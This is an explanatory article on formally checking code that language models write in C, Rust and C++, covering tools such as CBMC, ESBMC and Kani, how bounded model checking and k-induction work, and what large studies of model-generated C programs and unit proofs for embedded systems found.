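# Formal checking of code that language models write in C, Rust and other mainstream languages

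## What formal tools check in ordinary code, and what their answers mean

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to establish that a program has a stated property in every possible execution. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it doesn't show what happens on other inputs. Formal tools read the program text and reason about whole ranges of inputs at once. They matter more now that language models produce software in bulk. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that this code appears faster than people can review it, and that its errors are harder to spot than those in hand-written code because the generated code looks right.

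### The languages that language models write in

Most of this code is in ordinary programming languages, and much of it goes into software that already exists. In September 2026, coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own, wrote the first drafts of 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) on the hosting site GitHub. That was more than 40% of all pull requests, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub could count only the agents it detected, so the true share is probably higher.

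The evidence on which languages models write in is less direct. Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, C++ and C# together accounted for nearly 80% of new repositories in GitHub's 2025 figures, as summarised in It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. Language models lean towards Python when they are free to choose. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Python was the language that models of the time used most in 23 of 40 cases where C, C++ or Rust would have suited the project better.

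Fewer C projects appear to have taken up coding agents, but those that have use them about as heavily as projects in most other languages. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular repositories and found agent instruction files in 40.8% of the TypeScript projects but only 13.0% of the C projects. *Agentic Much?* (2026) measured the share of AI-assisted commits in projects that already used agents and found it similar across most languages, including C, C++ and Rust.

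Another option is to have the language model write in a language built for verification, usually Dafny. The programmer states what each method must achieve, a verifier checks the method against that statement for all permitted inputs, and a compiler then translates the result into Python, Java or C++. This is attractive for a new, self-contained component, but it doesn't help with a patch to an existing C library. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) also reports about 400 million Python files on GitHub but only 120,000 Dafny files, so language models have seen far less Dafny. GPT-5.5 produced a verified Dafny solution at the first attempt for 11.6% of 250 competition problems. A system that fed the verifier's errors back for repair reached 56.4%, which suggests that the lack of Dafny examples is becoming less of an obstacle.

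Speed was a worse problem. Of the 127 easy and medium solutions that the AxDafny system verified, only 38 passed the original tests once compiled to Python. The other 89 ran out of time or memory. The Dafny specifications constrained the answers but not the running time, and Dafny's own sets and maps run slowly in Python.

A verification language does not supply the statement of what the program should do either. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) re-ran an earlier Dafny pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of the accepted samples contained no statement about the method's result, because the pipeline's example prompt had none either. Dafny had still proved that the methods were well formed and terminated, which is useful but close to what a tool for ordinary code can check without a specification.

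### Safety properties and functional properties

Consider a C function that computes a percentage:

```c
int percent(int part, int whole) {
    if (whole <= 0) return 0;
    return part * 100 / whole;
}
```

The function passes the tests most people would write: 1 out of 4 gives 25, and 5 out of 0 gives 0. But a signed 32-bit integer cannot hold a value above 2,147,483,647, so multiplying `part` by 100 overflows once `part` reaches 21,474,837. On a typical machine the product wraps round to a negative number, and 21,474,837 out of 21,474,837 gives −99%.

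C does not guarantee even that much, because signed overflow is undefined behaviour, an operation for which the language standard gives a program no meaning. The current standard "imposes no requirements" on what happens next, as quoted in Svoboda's *Educational Undefined Behavior White Paper*. A compiler may therefore assume that the overflow never occurs and optimise on that basis, so the symptoms can change with the compiler settings. Reading past the end of an array and using memory after freeing it are also undefined. By March 2026 the C committee had voted to remove the undefined behaviour from 36 listed items in the next standard, by Uecker's count in *Ghosts and Demons* (2026).

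An overflow of this kind is wrong whatever the program is for, so a tool can look for it without a description of the program's purpose. The same is true of the other built-in safety properties, chiefly memory safety (the program touches only memory it validly holds) and the absence of division by zero. Rust's compiler already rules out many memory errors, but it relies on the programmer to ensure that operations inside blocks marked `unsafe` are valid. It also does not rule out panics, which are deliberate aborts that follow events such as an out-of-range index. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rust checker that covers both unsafe operations and panics without needing annotations in the code it checks.

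Which built-in checks a project runs depends heavily on the tool's default settings. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, studied 24 open-source projects that use Kani or CBMC, a checker for C. The CBMC projects enabled 96.9% of the checks that were on by default and 52.8% of the optional ones. The Kani projects enabled all of the default checks and none of the optional ones.

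Functional properties concern what this particular program should do. Should 2 out of 3 give 66 or 67? When `whole` is 0, should the function return 0 or report an error? The C standard doesn't settle these questions. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4 and another expects 1, 3, 4. A language model will implement one of the two, though the request doesn't specify which. Somebody has to state the intent in a form that a tool can check. Programmers can do this by writing tests and assertions in their existing language, such as Python, Java, C++ or Rust.

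Language models can also draft these statements. Lahiri reports that their drafts caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. But a wrong statement can pass as easily as a right one. Expert reviewers rated a GPT-4 specification for finding the common elements of two lists as strong, although a function that always returned the empty list would have satisfied it. People make such mistakes too. In a collection of mostly handwritten harnesses (the small programs that set up a check), Kolyakov and colleagues found wrongly stated properties in 35 harnesses across ten projects. In the encryption library s2n-tls, harnesses verified successfully even though an assertion in them lacked a pair of parentheses. The assertion was meant to compare a two-byte value with its expected value, but it could hold for wrong values whenever the upper byte was not zero.

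### Proved, refuted, warned, unknown

Many of these tools rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over integers, bit-vectors, arrays and the like can be made true. The tool builds a formula that describes the program's executions and adds the negation of the property. For the overflow in `percent`, the question becomes whether there are values with

whole > 0 and part × 100 > 2,147,483,647

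Suppose a C function computes a percentage as `part * 100 / whole` using signed 32-bit integers. To check whether the multiplication can overflow, a tool can build a formula that is satisfied by any inputs for which `part * 100` is too large or too small for 32 bits. A solver then finds a pair such as `part = 21,474,837`, `whole = 1`. The tool has refuted the property and can give a counterexample, meaning concrete inputs and the execution they lead to. If callers only pass values with 0 ≤ `part` ≤ `whole` ≤ 1,000,000, that condition can be added to the formula. No values then satisfy it, so the tool has proved that the multiplication cannot overflow under that assumption.

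Other tools approximate the values each variable might hold at each line, rather than searching for concrete ones, and issue a warning where the approximation allows a violation. A crude analyzer that ignored the `if` in `percent` would treat `whole` as possibly 0 on the third line and warn of a division by zero. That warning is a false alarm, because no real execution can cause the violation. A bug finder that took the `if` into account but checked only divisions would miss the overflow and report nothing, so its output would give no sign of the defect.

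Sometimes the tool reaches no verdict, usually because the solver runs out of time or memory. This result is no evidence that the property being checked holds or fails. Delmas and colleagues report that Kani could not finish checking Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor over all 64-bit inputs within an hour. Of the 2,005 checks that Kolyakov and colleagues ran, only 54 exceeded their limits, but maintainers had already tuned those checks to their projects, so someone running a tool on unfamiliar code should expect more unfinished checks.

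A tool is sound if it never misses a violation of the kind it checks. The lecture notes *Program Analysis* call a tool complete if it raises no false alarms, and add that analyses generally lack soundness, completeness or both. A checker that was always both sound and complete could decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. If an out-of-bounds access were added as the last step of a program whose memory accesses are all safe, the checker would report a violation exactly when the program reaches that step. According to slides from the University of Maryland, tools therefore accept false alarms, missed errors or some of each, because an analyzer that never terminates only confuses its users.

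Although a missed defect is in principle much worse than a false alarm, Bertrand Meyer points out in Communications of the ACM that false alarms can be almost as bad in practice, and that tool builders can tolerate very few of them. According to the abstract of a 2016 talk at SPLASH, a programming conference, analyses that are sound for a restricted version of a language are typically not sound for the full language. So "sound" here means sound within the tool's stated assumptions, which may exclude features such as code that inspects or rewrites itself at run time.

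Whether a report is a false alarm can depend on code outside the function. The overflow in `percent` is real if some caller can pass 21,474,837. If the only caller passes the number of pages in a document, the counterexample is correct for the function on its own, but the overflow can't happen in the whole program.

### Harnesses, contracts and loop invariants

Information about callers has to come from somewhere. One place for it is a harness, a small program that sets up arbitrary inputs, states assumptions about them and calls the code under check. For CBMC it could look like this:

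```c
void check_percent(void) {
    int part = nondet_int(), whole = nondet_int();
    __CPROVER_assume(0 <= part && part <= whole && whole <= 1000000);
    int r = percent(part, whole);
    assert(0 <= r && r <= 100);
}
```

A harness resembles a unit test, except that `nondet_int()` stands for every possible integer. The median harness in the projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied had seven lines. The assumptions in a harness need as much care as the code, because if they contradict each other, no execution remains and every assertion holds trivially.

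A contract attaches the same information to the function. Its precondition is what callers must ensure (here, the bounds on `part` and `whole`), and its postcondition is what the function then ensures (a result from 0 to 100). Once a tool has checked `percent` against its contract, it can use the contract in place of the function's body when checking callers.

A tool that checks a loop one iteration at a time can check only a limited number of iterations. To cover all of them, it needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop and after every iteration. Breen and colleagues give the example of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, with i as the counter and s as the running sum. The invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2. It holds at the start, when both are 0. If it holds before an iteration, the loop adds i + 1 to the sum, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2,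 so it also holds afterwards, when the counter is i + 1. When the loop ends with i = n, the sum is therefore n(n + 1)/2 for any n.

With a loop invariant, Kani took 0.54 seconds to check the greatest-common-divisor function that it had not finished checking after an hour without one. However, it proved only that the result is positive, which is a weaker property than the original check's requirement that the result divide both inputs. Finding an invariant also takes real work, and only three of the 24 projects that Kolyakov and colleagues examined contained any.

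The tool families differ mainly in how much of this material they need. Bounded model checkers such as CBMC and Kani search every execution up to a fixed number of loop iterations. Deductive verifiers turn annotated code into logical statements and pass them to a prover. Static analyzers approximate the program's behaviour without running it, some soundly and others using heuristics. Type checkers enforce rules about where each kind of value can be used, and equivalence checkers compare two versions of a program.

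| Tool family | What a human or language model must supply | What a clean result covers | What a failure gives back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checker | A harness with input assumptions, stand-ins for missing code and often a loop bound; assertions for functional properties | All executions within the bound and the assumptions, for the checks switched on | A counterexample with input values and a trace, or notice that the loop bound was too low |
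| Deductive verifier | Contracts, loop invariants and often intermediate assertions | All inputs that meet the precondition, for any number of iterations | The statement the prover could not establish; either the code or an annotation may be at fault |
| Sound static analyzer | The code, an entry point and some facts about its surroundings | No violation of the checked kinds in any execution, within the stated assumptions | A warning at a line, which may be a false alarm |
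| Heuristic bug finder | The code, sometimes with project-specific rules | Only that none of the tool's rules matched | A warning, often with a suspected path through the code |
| Type checker | Type annotations, where the compiler cannot infer them | No type errors in the parts of the program that the types cover | An error message at a line |
| Equivalence checker | The original program, the new one and a rule for matching their inputs and outputs | The new program behaves only in ways the original allowed, up to a bound in some tools | Often an input on which the two versions differ |

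## Bounded model checking of C programs written by language models

Researchers have run a bounded model checker on hundreds of thousands of C programs written by language models. They could check so many because a complete program already has an entry point and the safety properties are built into the checker, so they did not need to write a harness or a specification for each program.

The two relevant checkers are CBMC and ESBMC. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) says that CBMC either demonstrates a violated assertion or proves the assertions safe under a given bound. ESBMC started from the same code base, but *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey partly by the tool's lead developer, reports that its developers have since replaced or extended nearly every component. CBMC mostly reduces a program to a formula over true-or-false variables,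 and a SAT solver decides whether some assignment makes the formula true. ESBMC passes integers and arrays directly to an SMT solver and can also attempt proofs that hold without a bound.

CBMC appears to be the more common choice in ordinary projects. In a preliminary search of GitHub, Kolyakov and colleagues found 38 repositories for CBMC and 10 for ESBMC. But the large measurements of generated code all used ESBMC.

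### From a loop to a formula

The following function contains a common mistake:

```c
void fill(void) {
    int a[4];
    unsigned n = nondet_uint();
    __CPROVER_assume(n <= 4);
    for (unsigned i = 0; i <= n; i++)
        a[i] = 0;
}
```

The value of `n` is arbitrary but at most 4. The loop should run while `i < n`, but it runs `n + 1` times. When `n` is 4, the fifth iteration writes to `a[4]`, one place past the end of the array. For smaller values the writes stay within the array, and a test with `n` equal to 3 passes.

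CBMC first puts the code into a simpler form. Gurfinkel's *Introduction to CBMC* (2012) gives the example of `j = i++`, which becomes two separate assignments, and every `for` loop becomes a `while` loop. CBMC then replaces the loop with nested copies of its body, each behind its own test of the loop condition, as Diffblue's *CProver manual* illustrates. With an unwinding bound of 4, the loop in `fill` turns into this:

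```c
i = 0;
if (i <= n) { a[i] = 0; i = i + 1;
  if (i <= n) { a[i] = 0; i = i + 1;
    if (i <= n) { a[i] = 0; i = i + 1;
      if (i <= n) { a[i] = 0; i = i + 1;
        assert(!(i <= n));
      } } } }
```

The final assertion, called the unwinding assertion, fails if the loop condition could still be true after the fourth copy. The checker also adds the property `i < 4` before each write, because the array has four elements.

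A program variable changes over time, but a variable in a formula has only one value. The checker therefore gives `i` a new name at every assignment, and the program becomes a set of equations:

i₀ = 0, i₁ = i₀ + 1, i₂ = i₁ + 1, i₃ = i₂ + 1, i₄ = i₃ + 1

The array gets new names in the same way. A set of slides titled *CBMC* describes an array write as a function that returns the new value at the written index and the old value at every other index. So a₁ equals a₀ except at position i₀, where it holds 0. After an `if`, another equation selects the version from the branch that ran.

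Each copy of the body runs only if the loop condition has held every time so far. Let g₁ stand for i₀ ≤ n, g₂ for g₁ ∧ i₁ ≤ n, and so on up to g₄. The checker joins all of this, together with the assumption n ≤ 4, to the negation of the properties. For the array writes, the negation is true if at least one of them goes out of bounds:

(g₁ ∧ i₀ ≥ 4) ∨ (g₂ ∧ i₁ ≥ 4) ∨ (g₃ ∧ i₂ ≥ 4) ∨ (g₄ ∧ i₃ ≥ 4)

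The equations set i₀, i₁, i₂ and i₃ to 0, 1, 2 and 3, so no part of this formula can be true. The checker therefore finds no bad write in the four copies. But the unwinding assertion can fail. Its negation is g₄ ∧ i₄ ≤ n, which is true when n = 4 because i₄ is 4, so the checker reports that four copies were too few.

With five copies, the formula gains g₅ ∧ i₄ ≥ 4. Setting n to 4 satisfies it. The solver returns values for all the variables, and the checker translates them into a counterexample: `n` is 4, `i` takes the values 0 to 4, and the fifth iteration writes to `a[4]`. The unwinding assertion now holds, because a sixth iteration would need 5 ≤ n.

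Suppose the programmer changes the condition to `i < n`. Four copies are then enough, and the checks on the writes and the unwinding assertion both pass. Although the method is bounded, this is a full proof for every permitted value of `n`, because no execution goes past the fourth copy. If the programmer had kept the mistake and switched off the unwinding assertion, a run with four copies would have reported success.

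The general formula is usually written in terms of states, where a state consists of the current position in the program and the values of all variables. In the version that Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, give, it reads:

BMC(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

Here I(s₁) holds if s₁ is a possible starting state, T(s, s′) holds if one step of the program leads from s to s′, and φ is the safety property. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some execution violates φ within its first k states. k is the number of states, whereas the unwinding bound that a user sets is the number of copies of a loop body.

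### Choosing the bound

For simple loops, the checker can find the bound itself. The CBMC training page *Loop unwinding* shows a loop that counts to 10, which CBMC unrolls without help, and contrasts it with a loop whose limit is a variable. According to *What is loop unwinding?*, CBMC stops copying the loop body once it can simplify the loop condition to false. The page also gives an example where this doesn't happen, a loop that adds an unconstrained `step` to `i` until `i` reaches 5. Since `step` might be 0, no number of copies is certain to be enough.

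Some software suits bounded model checking because its loops have known limits. The *cbmc user manual* gives the example of car controllers, which must respond within a fixed time, and says that unwinding assertions can verify such limits. For other software, someone has to choose a loop bound. Kolyakov and colleagues found that 54% of the CBMC and Kani checks in the 24 projects they studied set one explicitly.

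A larger bound covers more executions but produces a larger formula. *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction Verification for Fast Bug Detection* (2017) notes that the bound needed to unroll every loop fully is often impractically large. No such bound exists for a server that handles requests until someone switches it off.

### k-induction

ESBMC's way past the bound is k-induction, a form of proof by induction that assumes several previous steps instead of one. Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants (extended version)*, describe three checks, which the tool repeats for increasing values of k:

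- The base case looks for a counterexample within k iterations from the program's real starting state. This is ordinary bounded model checking.
- The forward condition asks whether every loop has finished within k iterations. If so, the base case has already covered all executions. It plays the same part as the unwinding assertion.
- The inductive step starts from an arbitrary state, assumes that the property has held for k iterations in a row, and checks that it also holds in the next one.

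If the base case finds no counterexample and the inductive step succeeds, the property holds for any number of iterations. Consider a loop that writes to a four-element array again and again, with no limit on how long it runs:

```c
unsigned i = 0, j = 0;
while (nondet_bool()) {
    a[i] = 0;
    i++; j++;
    if (j == 4) { i = 0; j = 0; }
}
```

The forward condition never succeeds here, because the loop can always continue. The inductive step also fails at k = 1, because it allows any starting state in which the current write is safe. One such state is `i` = 3 and `j` = 0, from which the next write goes to `a[4]`. The real program can't reach that state, because `i` and `j` are always equal, so the failure isn't evidence of a bug and ESBMC tries a larger k.

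The proof succeeds at k = 5. For five writes in a row to be safe, `i` must be below 4 at each one. If `i` had increased by one each time, it would have reached at least 4, so it must have been reset between two of the writes. After a reset the two variables are equal and stay equal, so the next write is also safe.

An invariant can make a small k sufficient. Rocha and colleagues' tool infers linear relations between variables. Assuming `i` = `j`, k = 1 would be enough for this loop. For other programs, the inductive step keeps failing until the tool reaches its time limit. The tool then returns "unknown", unless the base case has already found a bug.

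### The FormAI programs

In 2023, Tihanyi and colleagues used ESBMC to label 112,000 C programs that GPT-3.5-turbo had written. To get varied programs, they built each prompt from the template "Write a unique C [Type] example program in a [Style] style." A script picked one of 200 types, such as a QR code reader or a Wi-Fi signal analyser, and one of 100 styles, such as "relaxed" or "mathematical". They also asked for at least 50 lines of code that would compile and run, but didn't mention security. Generating the collection took less than a day and cost about $200.

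They then gave ESBMC 30 seconds per program with an unwinding bound of 1. In the `fill` example, that bound would cover only the write to `a[0]`. ESBMC still found a violation in 57,389 of the 106,139 programs it could process, or 54%. The paper's headline figure of 51.24% is the share of all 112,000 programs, including those ESBMC never classified.

In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) checked a second collection, FormAI-v2, using k-induction instead of the low bound. They used the same template with nine language models and collected 331,000 programs that compiled. Removing near-copies left 310,531, averaging 86 lines. ESBMC ran for up to 500 seconds on each, with no limit on k, on a machine with 192 processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory.

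They had chosen these settings after trying others on a sample of 1,000 programs, and the results of that trial are worth seeing in their own right:

| ESBMC settings | Violation found | Verified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwinding bound 10, 1 second | 79 | 224 | 684 |
| Unwinding bound 1, 10 seconds | 399 | 527 | 61 |
| Unwinding bound 1, 1,000 seconds | 428 | 538 | 21 |
| k-induction, 30 seconds | 448 | 494 | 45 |
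| k-induction, 300 seconds | 491 | 471 | 25 |
| k-induction, 500 seconds | 519 | 416 | not stated |

The share of programs with a violation ranges from 8% to 52%, although every row covers the same programs. A high bound with a short time limit works worst, because the checker spends its time unrolling loops and rarely reaches an answer. Deeper checks also verify fewer programs. With a bound of 1, more than a hundred additional programs counted as verified.

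Across FormAI-v2, ESBMC found a violation in 62.07% of the programs and verified 8.27%. It ran out of time on 26.99%, and the remaining 2.67% produced errors, for example because ESBMC could not parse the code. Tihanyi and colleagues call 62% a lower bound because some of the programs that timed out probably contain violations too. The bound holds only if the reported violations are real, and many of them come from one simple coding habit.

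### How much comes from reading input

The 2024 run produced 765,366 reports, or about four for each program with at least one violation. Errors in dereferencing pointers made up 54.5% of them. Most of these were possible uses of a null pointer, which accounted for 37.8% of all reports. C's `malloc` returns a null pointer when it can't provide memory, so a program that uses the result without checking it can trigger this report even if the allocation almost never fails.

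The next largest class, at 28.0%, was "buffer overflow on scanf". The C function `scanf` reads what a user types and stores it in the program's variables. In the 2023 collection, `scanf` and its file-reading version `fscanf` accounted for 88,049 of 197,800 reports, or 44.5%.

Some of these reports describe serious bugs. If a program uses `scanf` to read text of any length into a 20-character array, a long line overwrites the memory after the array. But the label also covers much milder cases. Tihanyi and colleagues open with a GPT-4 program that reads two integers and prints their sum. ESBMC reports a possible overflow in the addition, which is real, and two buffer overflows at the `scanf` calls. These calls can't overflow a buffer, because reading an integer with `%d` stores exactly one `int`, though typing a number too large for an `int` is still undefined behaviour.

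In the same example, when the prompt asked GPT-4 to avoid security vulnerabilities, it added a test that the user had typed a number, but the checker still gave all three reports. When the prompt specifically mentioned integer overflow, GPT-4 added a range test. The paper counts this as another failure, although the range test shown in the paper does prevent the overflow if it runs before the addition.

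The totals count reports and not programs, so they leave open how many programs would pass if ESBMC ignored `scanf`. The effect on comparisons between language models is easier to see:

| Language model | Violation found | Verified | Timed out | `scanf` share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 67.0% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.1% | 7.3% | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 63.9% | 9.5% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
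| Falcon2-11B | 63.2% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 8.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Falcon-180B | 62.1% | 6.5% | 28.7% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 42.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 52.7% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama2-13B | 51.3% | 12.4% | 31.8% | 8.6% |

The order in the first column is only a rough guide to which models write safer code. GPT-4o-mini ranks as safer than Gemma-7B there, but ESBMC timed out on more than a third of GPT-4o-mini's programs, which were also the longest on average. If every timed-out program contained a violation, GPT-4o-mini's share would be 94% and Gemma-7B's 83%. Counting reports per thousand lines of code gives yet another order, with GPT-4o-mini best at 16.5 and Gemma-7B worst at 43.7. Tihanyi and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that no model is clearly the best.

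All nine language models are now far behind the best available, so these percentages are out of date. The prompts were also unusual. Few developers ask for a self-contained program in a "romantic" style, and a program that reads user input with `scanf` is more typical of a programming course than of a C library.

### What "verification successful" covers

In the 2023 collection, the label "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k" meant only that ESBMC had found no violation with one copy of each loop body. FormAI-v2 uses the same label for 25,674 programs, but for these ESBMC either explored every execution to its end or completed an inductive proof, so the result doesn't depend on a loop bound.

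Verification still covers only the kinds of violation that ESBMC checks, such as bad memory accesses, overflows and memory leaks. Tihanyi and colleagues list command injection, SQL injection and weak cryptography among the problems that a verified program may still have. No one checked whether the programs did what the prompt asked, so a program meant to read QR codes could count as verified even if it only printed a welcome message and exited.

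A high verified share is hard to interpret, because simple programs have fewer places for a violation and are easier for ESBMC to finish checking. CodeLlama-13B had the highest share, at 15.5%, but Tihanyi and colleagues leave open whether the verified programs show better coding or simply take no user input.

A proof also depends on the checker being correct. The generated programs were a good test of this because thousands of unrelated programs use combinations of C features that a tool's developers may never have tried. The 2023 collection exposed seven bugs in ESBMC, which its developers fixed, and others in CBMC and the Clang compiler. The 2024 paper reports seventeen bugs in ESBMC, thirteen of which the developers had already fixed. The seventeen included faults in the overflow checks for unsigned numbers and in the code that implements k-induction. Such faults can make a result wrong,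 so the 2023 paper by Tihanyi and colleagues goes too far in calling a reported violation "100% certain".

### Measurements on newer language models

Few later measurements of this kind exist, and no large one appears to cover C written by the leading language models of 2025 or 2026. Two studies from 2026 used ESBMC to check C++ written by smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

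The larger study, *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026), compared generated programs with human ones, which the FormAI studies did not do. It collected 7,223 programs from Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, and 1,695 human solutions to the same programming-contest problems. Among the programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict, it found a violation in 56.9% of the generated ones and 60.1% of the human ones. A share near 60% is therefore little evidence of a problem particular to language models.

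It may not measure real failures well either. ESBMC assumes a program can read any value, but a contest problem limits its inputs. Integer overflow accounted for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs with a violation. In one counterexample, the program reads n and computes n − 1, which overflows only if n is the smallest possible `int`, a value the problem's limits exclude.

ESBMC also failed to reach a verdict on most of the programs. At first it could not parse 56.5% of them, largely because of the header file `bits/stdc++.h`, which contest programmers often include. Three small edits to the source reduced that share to 26.0%, but many other programs timed out and only 39.9% got a verdict. The edits helped most with the human programs, raising the share with a verdict from 7.1% to 58.9%. A comparison on the unedited code would have included only a small and unusual group of human programs.

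Mahmud and colleagues used an unwinding bound of 10 and switched the unwinding assertions off, which caused the same problem as in the `fill` example. ESBMC reported success on 99 programs in which ordinary test runs, with extra run-time checks, had triggered a violation. In one of them, a loop runs more than two billion times and its `int` counter overflows, but ESBMC checked only the first ten iterations. With the unwinding assertion on, it would have reported that ten copies of the loop body were too few. Doubling the bound and the time limit didn't help overall. On the unedited programs, ESBMC then found 832 violations, down from 1,103, because it finished fewer checks.

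In the other study, *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four very small language models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, write C++ functions from written requirements. Most of the output didn't compile or contained empty functions. ESBMC checked the 293 functions in the usable output one at a time, with an unwinding bound of 8 and a 30-second limit for each. It verified 89 and found violations in 123. It couldn't handle another 75, mostly because they called parts of the C++ standard library that ESBMC doesn't support.

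ESBMC analyses simplified stand-ins instead of the real C++ library, and 96 of the 123 violations were in those stand-ins, mainly the ones for strings and maps. After the language models had used compiler errors to repair their code in two rounds, ESBMC could check 601 functions, and 179 of 224 violations were in the stand-ins, nearly the same proportion as before. Mahmud and colleagues did not count the violations in the stand-ins as defects in the generated code.

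That leaves 27 of the original 293 functions with a violation in the code the language model wrote. These violations may not be real bugs, because ESBMC called each function with arbitrary arguments and nobody checked whether the real callers could trigger them.

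## Harnesses and environment models written by language models for C components

The programs in FormAI-v2, the larger collection of generated C programs, average 86 lines, and ESBMC still ran out of time on 27% of them. Zephyr, an operating system for small connected devices, has about 2.25 million lines. To check it in one query, a bounded model checker would have to unroll nested loops and analyse each function again for every call to it. Both enlarge the formula the solver has to check, and solving time can grow exponentially with the formula's size. Engineers therefore check large C projects one component at a time, usually a function and some of the functions it calls.

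Checking a C component takes more setup than checking the self-contained programs that made the FormAI measurements possible. A component has no `main` function and gets its inputs from the rest of the project, so someone has to describe the rest of the project to the checker.

### The three choices in a unit proof

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) write unit proofs alongside the code and run them automatically as it changes, according to *A Unit Proofing Framework for Code-level Verification* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2024). A unit proof consists of a harness and the settings for one component. It specifies which functions the checker analyses with their real code (the scope), the unwinding bound for each loop, and what the checker assumes about everything outside the scope. These assumptions form the environment model, which covers the inputs from callers and the stand-ins for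 functions left out.

Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSOUP*, give an example in which one of these choices hides a bug. Slightly simplified, the code is:

```c
void process_record(uint8_t *dst) {
    size_t n = get_record_count();
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; i++)
        dst[i] = handle_record(i);
}

void caller(void) {
    uint8_t dst[10];
    process_record(dst);
}
```

The loop runs once too often, like the one in `fill`, so with ten records it writes to `dst[10]`, past the end of the array. Now suppose that `get_record_count` is outside the scope and the unit proof replaces it with this stand-in:

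```c
size_t get_record_count(void) {
    uint8_t ret = nondet_uchar();
    __CPROVER_assume(ret < 10);
    return ret;
}
```

With a ten-element array, CBMC reports no violation, because `n` is at most 9 and the loop writes only to `dst[0]` through `dst[9]`. If the assumption is instead `ret <= 10`, CBMC finds the execution in which `n` is 10 and reports the out-of-bounds write to `dst[10]`. The unwinding bound must allow eleven copies of the loop body for CBMC to reach that write. With one copy, it would check only `dst[0]`.

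The condition `ret < 10` is exactly what `process_record` needs to be safe with this array. It is a mistake only if the real `get_record_count` can return 10 and nobody checks.

### What handmade unit proofs miss

Unit proofs written by experts can also miss vulnerabilities. In a 2024 study, Amusuo and colleagues put 11 known vulnerabilities back into FreeRTOS, an operating system for embedded devices that AWS maintains, and ran the project's own unit proofs. These exposed only five. In three of the six misses, the harness described the inputs too narrowly. One harness assumed that a network packet always contained a header, but the vulnerability appeared only when the header was cut short. In another unit proof, the check for division by zero was switched off, and in another, the stand-in for a function did not check a pointer that the real function would have used.

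CBMC missed the remaining vulnerability because a function's parameters had changed and nobody had updated the unit proof to match. It assumed the call was to an unknown function, gave a warning and never checked the real code. Its developers have since turned that warning into an error. After the researchers repaired the unit proofs, CBMC found all 11 vulnerabilities and a new one.

The same group then tested how well unit proofs work when people build them by a fixed method. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) wrote 73 unit proofs by hand for components of the embedded operating systems FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT. They chose components with known memory-safety defects and put 89 defects back by reversing the fixes. One researcher did this, and the others wrote the unit proofs knowing only which functions to check and that each had a defect. Knowing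 that a defect was there may have made them more persistent.

They started with an unwinding bound of 1 for every loop. When CBMC's coverage report showed unreached code, they raised the bound of the loop responsible. When a violation came from an unknown input or a missing function, they added the weakest assumption that removed the violation. They then looked for real code that could break the assumptions, starting with those that seemed least likely to hold.

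This exposed 66 of the 89 defects, or 74%. Another eight appeared after the researchers raised a bound or widened the scope. Most of the defects hidden by a low bound involved copying a string into a fixed-size array. The overflow happens only after many iterations, but the first iteration already reaches the copying line, so the coverage report gave no reason to raise the bound.

The unit proofs missed 15 defects, 10 of them because CBMC ran out of memory. In 6 of those 10 cases, finding the defect required adding another source file, which used up the memory. The unit proofs also found 19 previously unknown defects, 12 of them out-of-bounds reads.

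The median unit proof took 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run, and covered 185 lines of C. Amusuo and colleagues calculate that an engineer could verify about 1,200 lines a day at this rate, whereas AWS had reported 1,500 lines a month for a new engineer. The comparison overstates the method's advantage because they timed only their last 21 unit proofs, after practising on 52, and left out the work of adapting to each operating system's build process.

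Eight of FreeRTOS's own unit proofs were also examined. One reached less than 6% of the code it was meant to check, and another reached 11% because it fixed the length of a packet at an invalid value. If either proof reported no errors, that would be little evidence that the code is correct.

### How AutoSOUP builds a unit proof

The 2025 study found language models too weak for this work. AutoSOUP, published a year later, uses GPT-5.3-Codex to automate most of the study's method and changes the method where it had missed defects. AutoSOUP starts from one function in a C project and uses CBMC as the checker.

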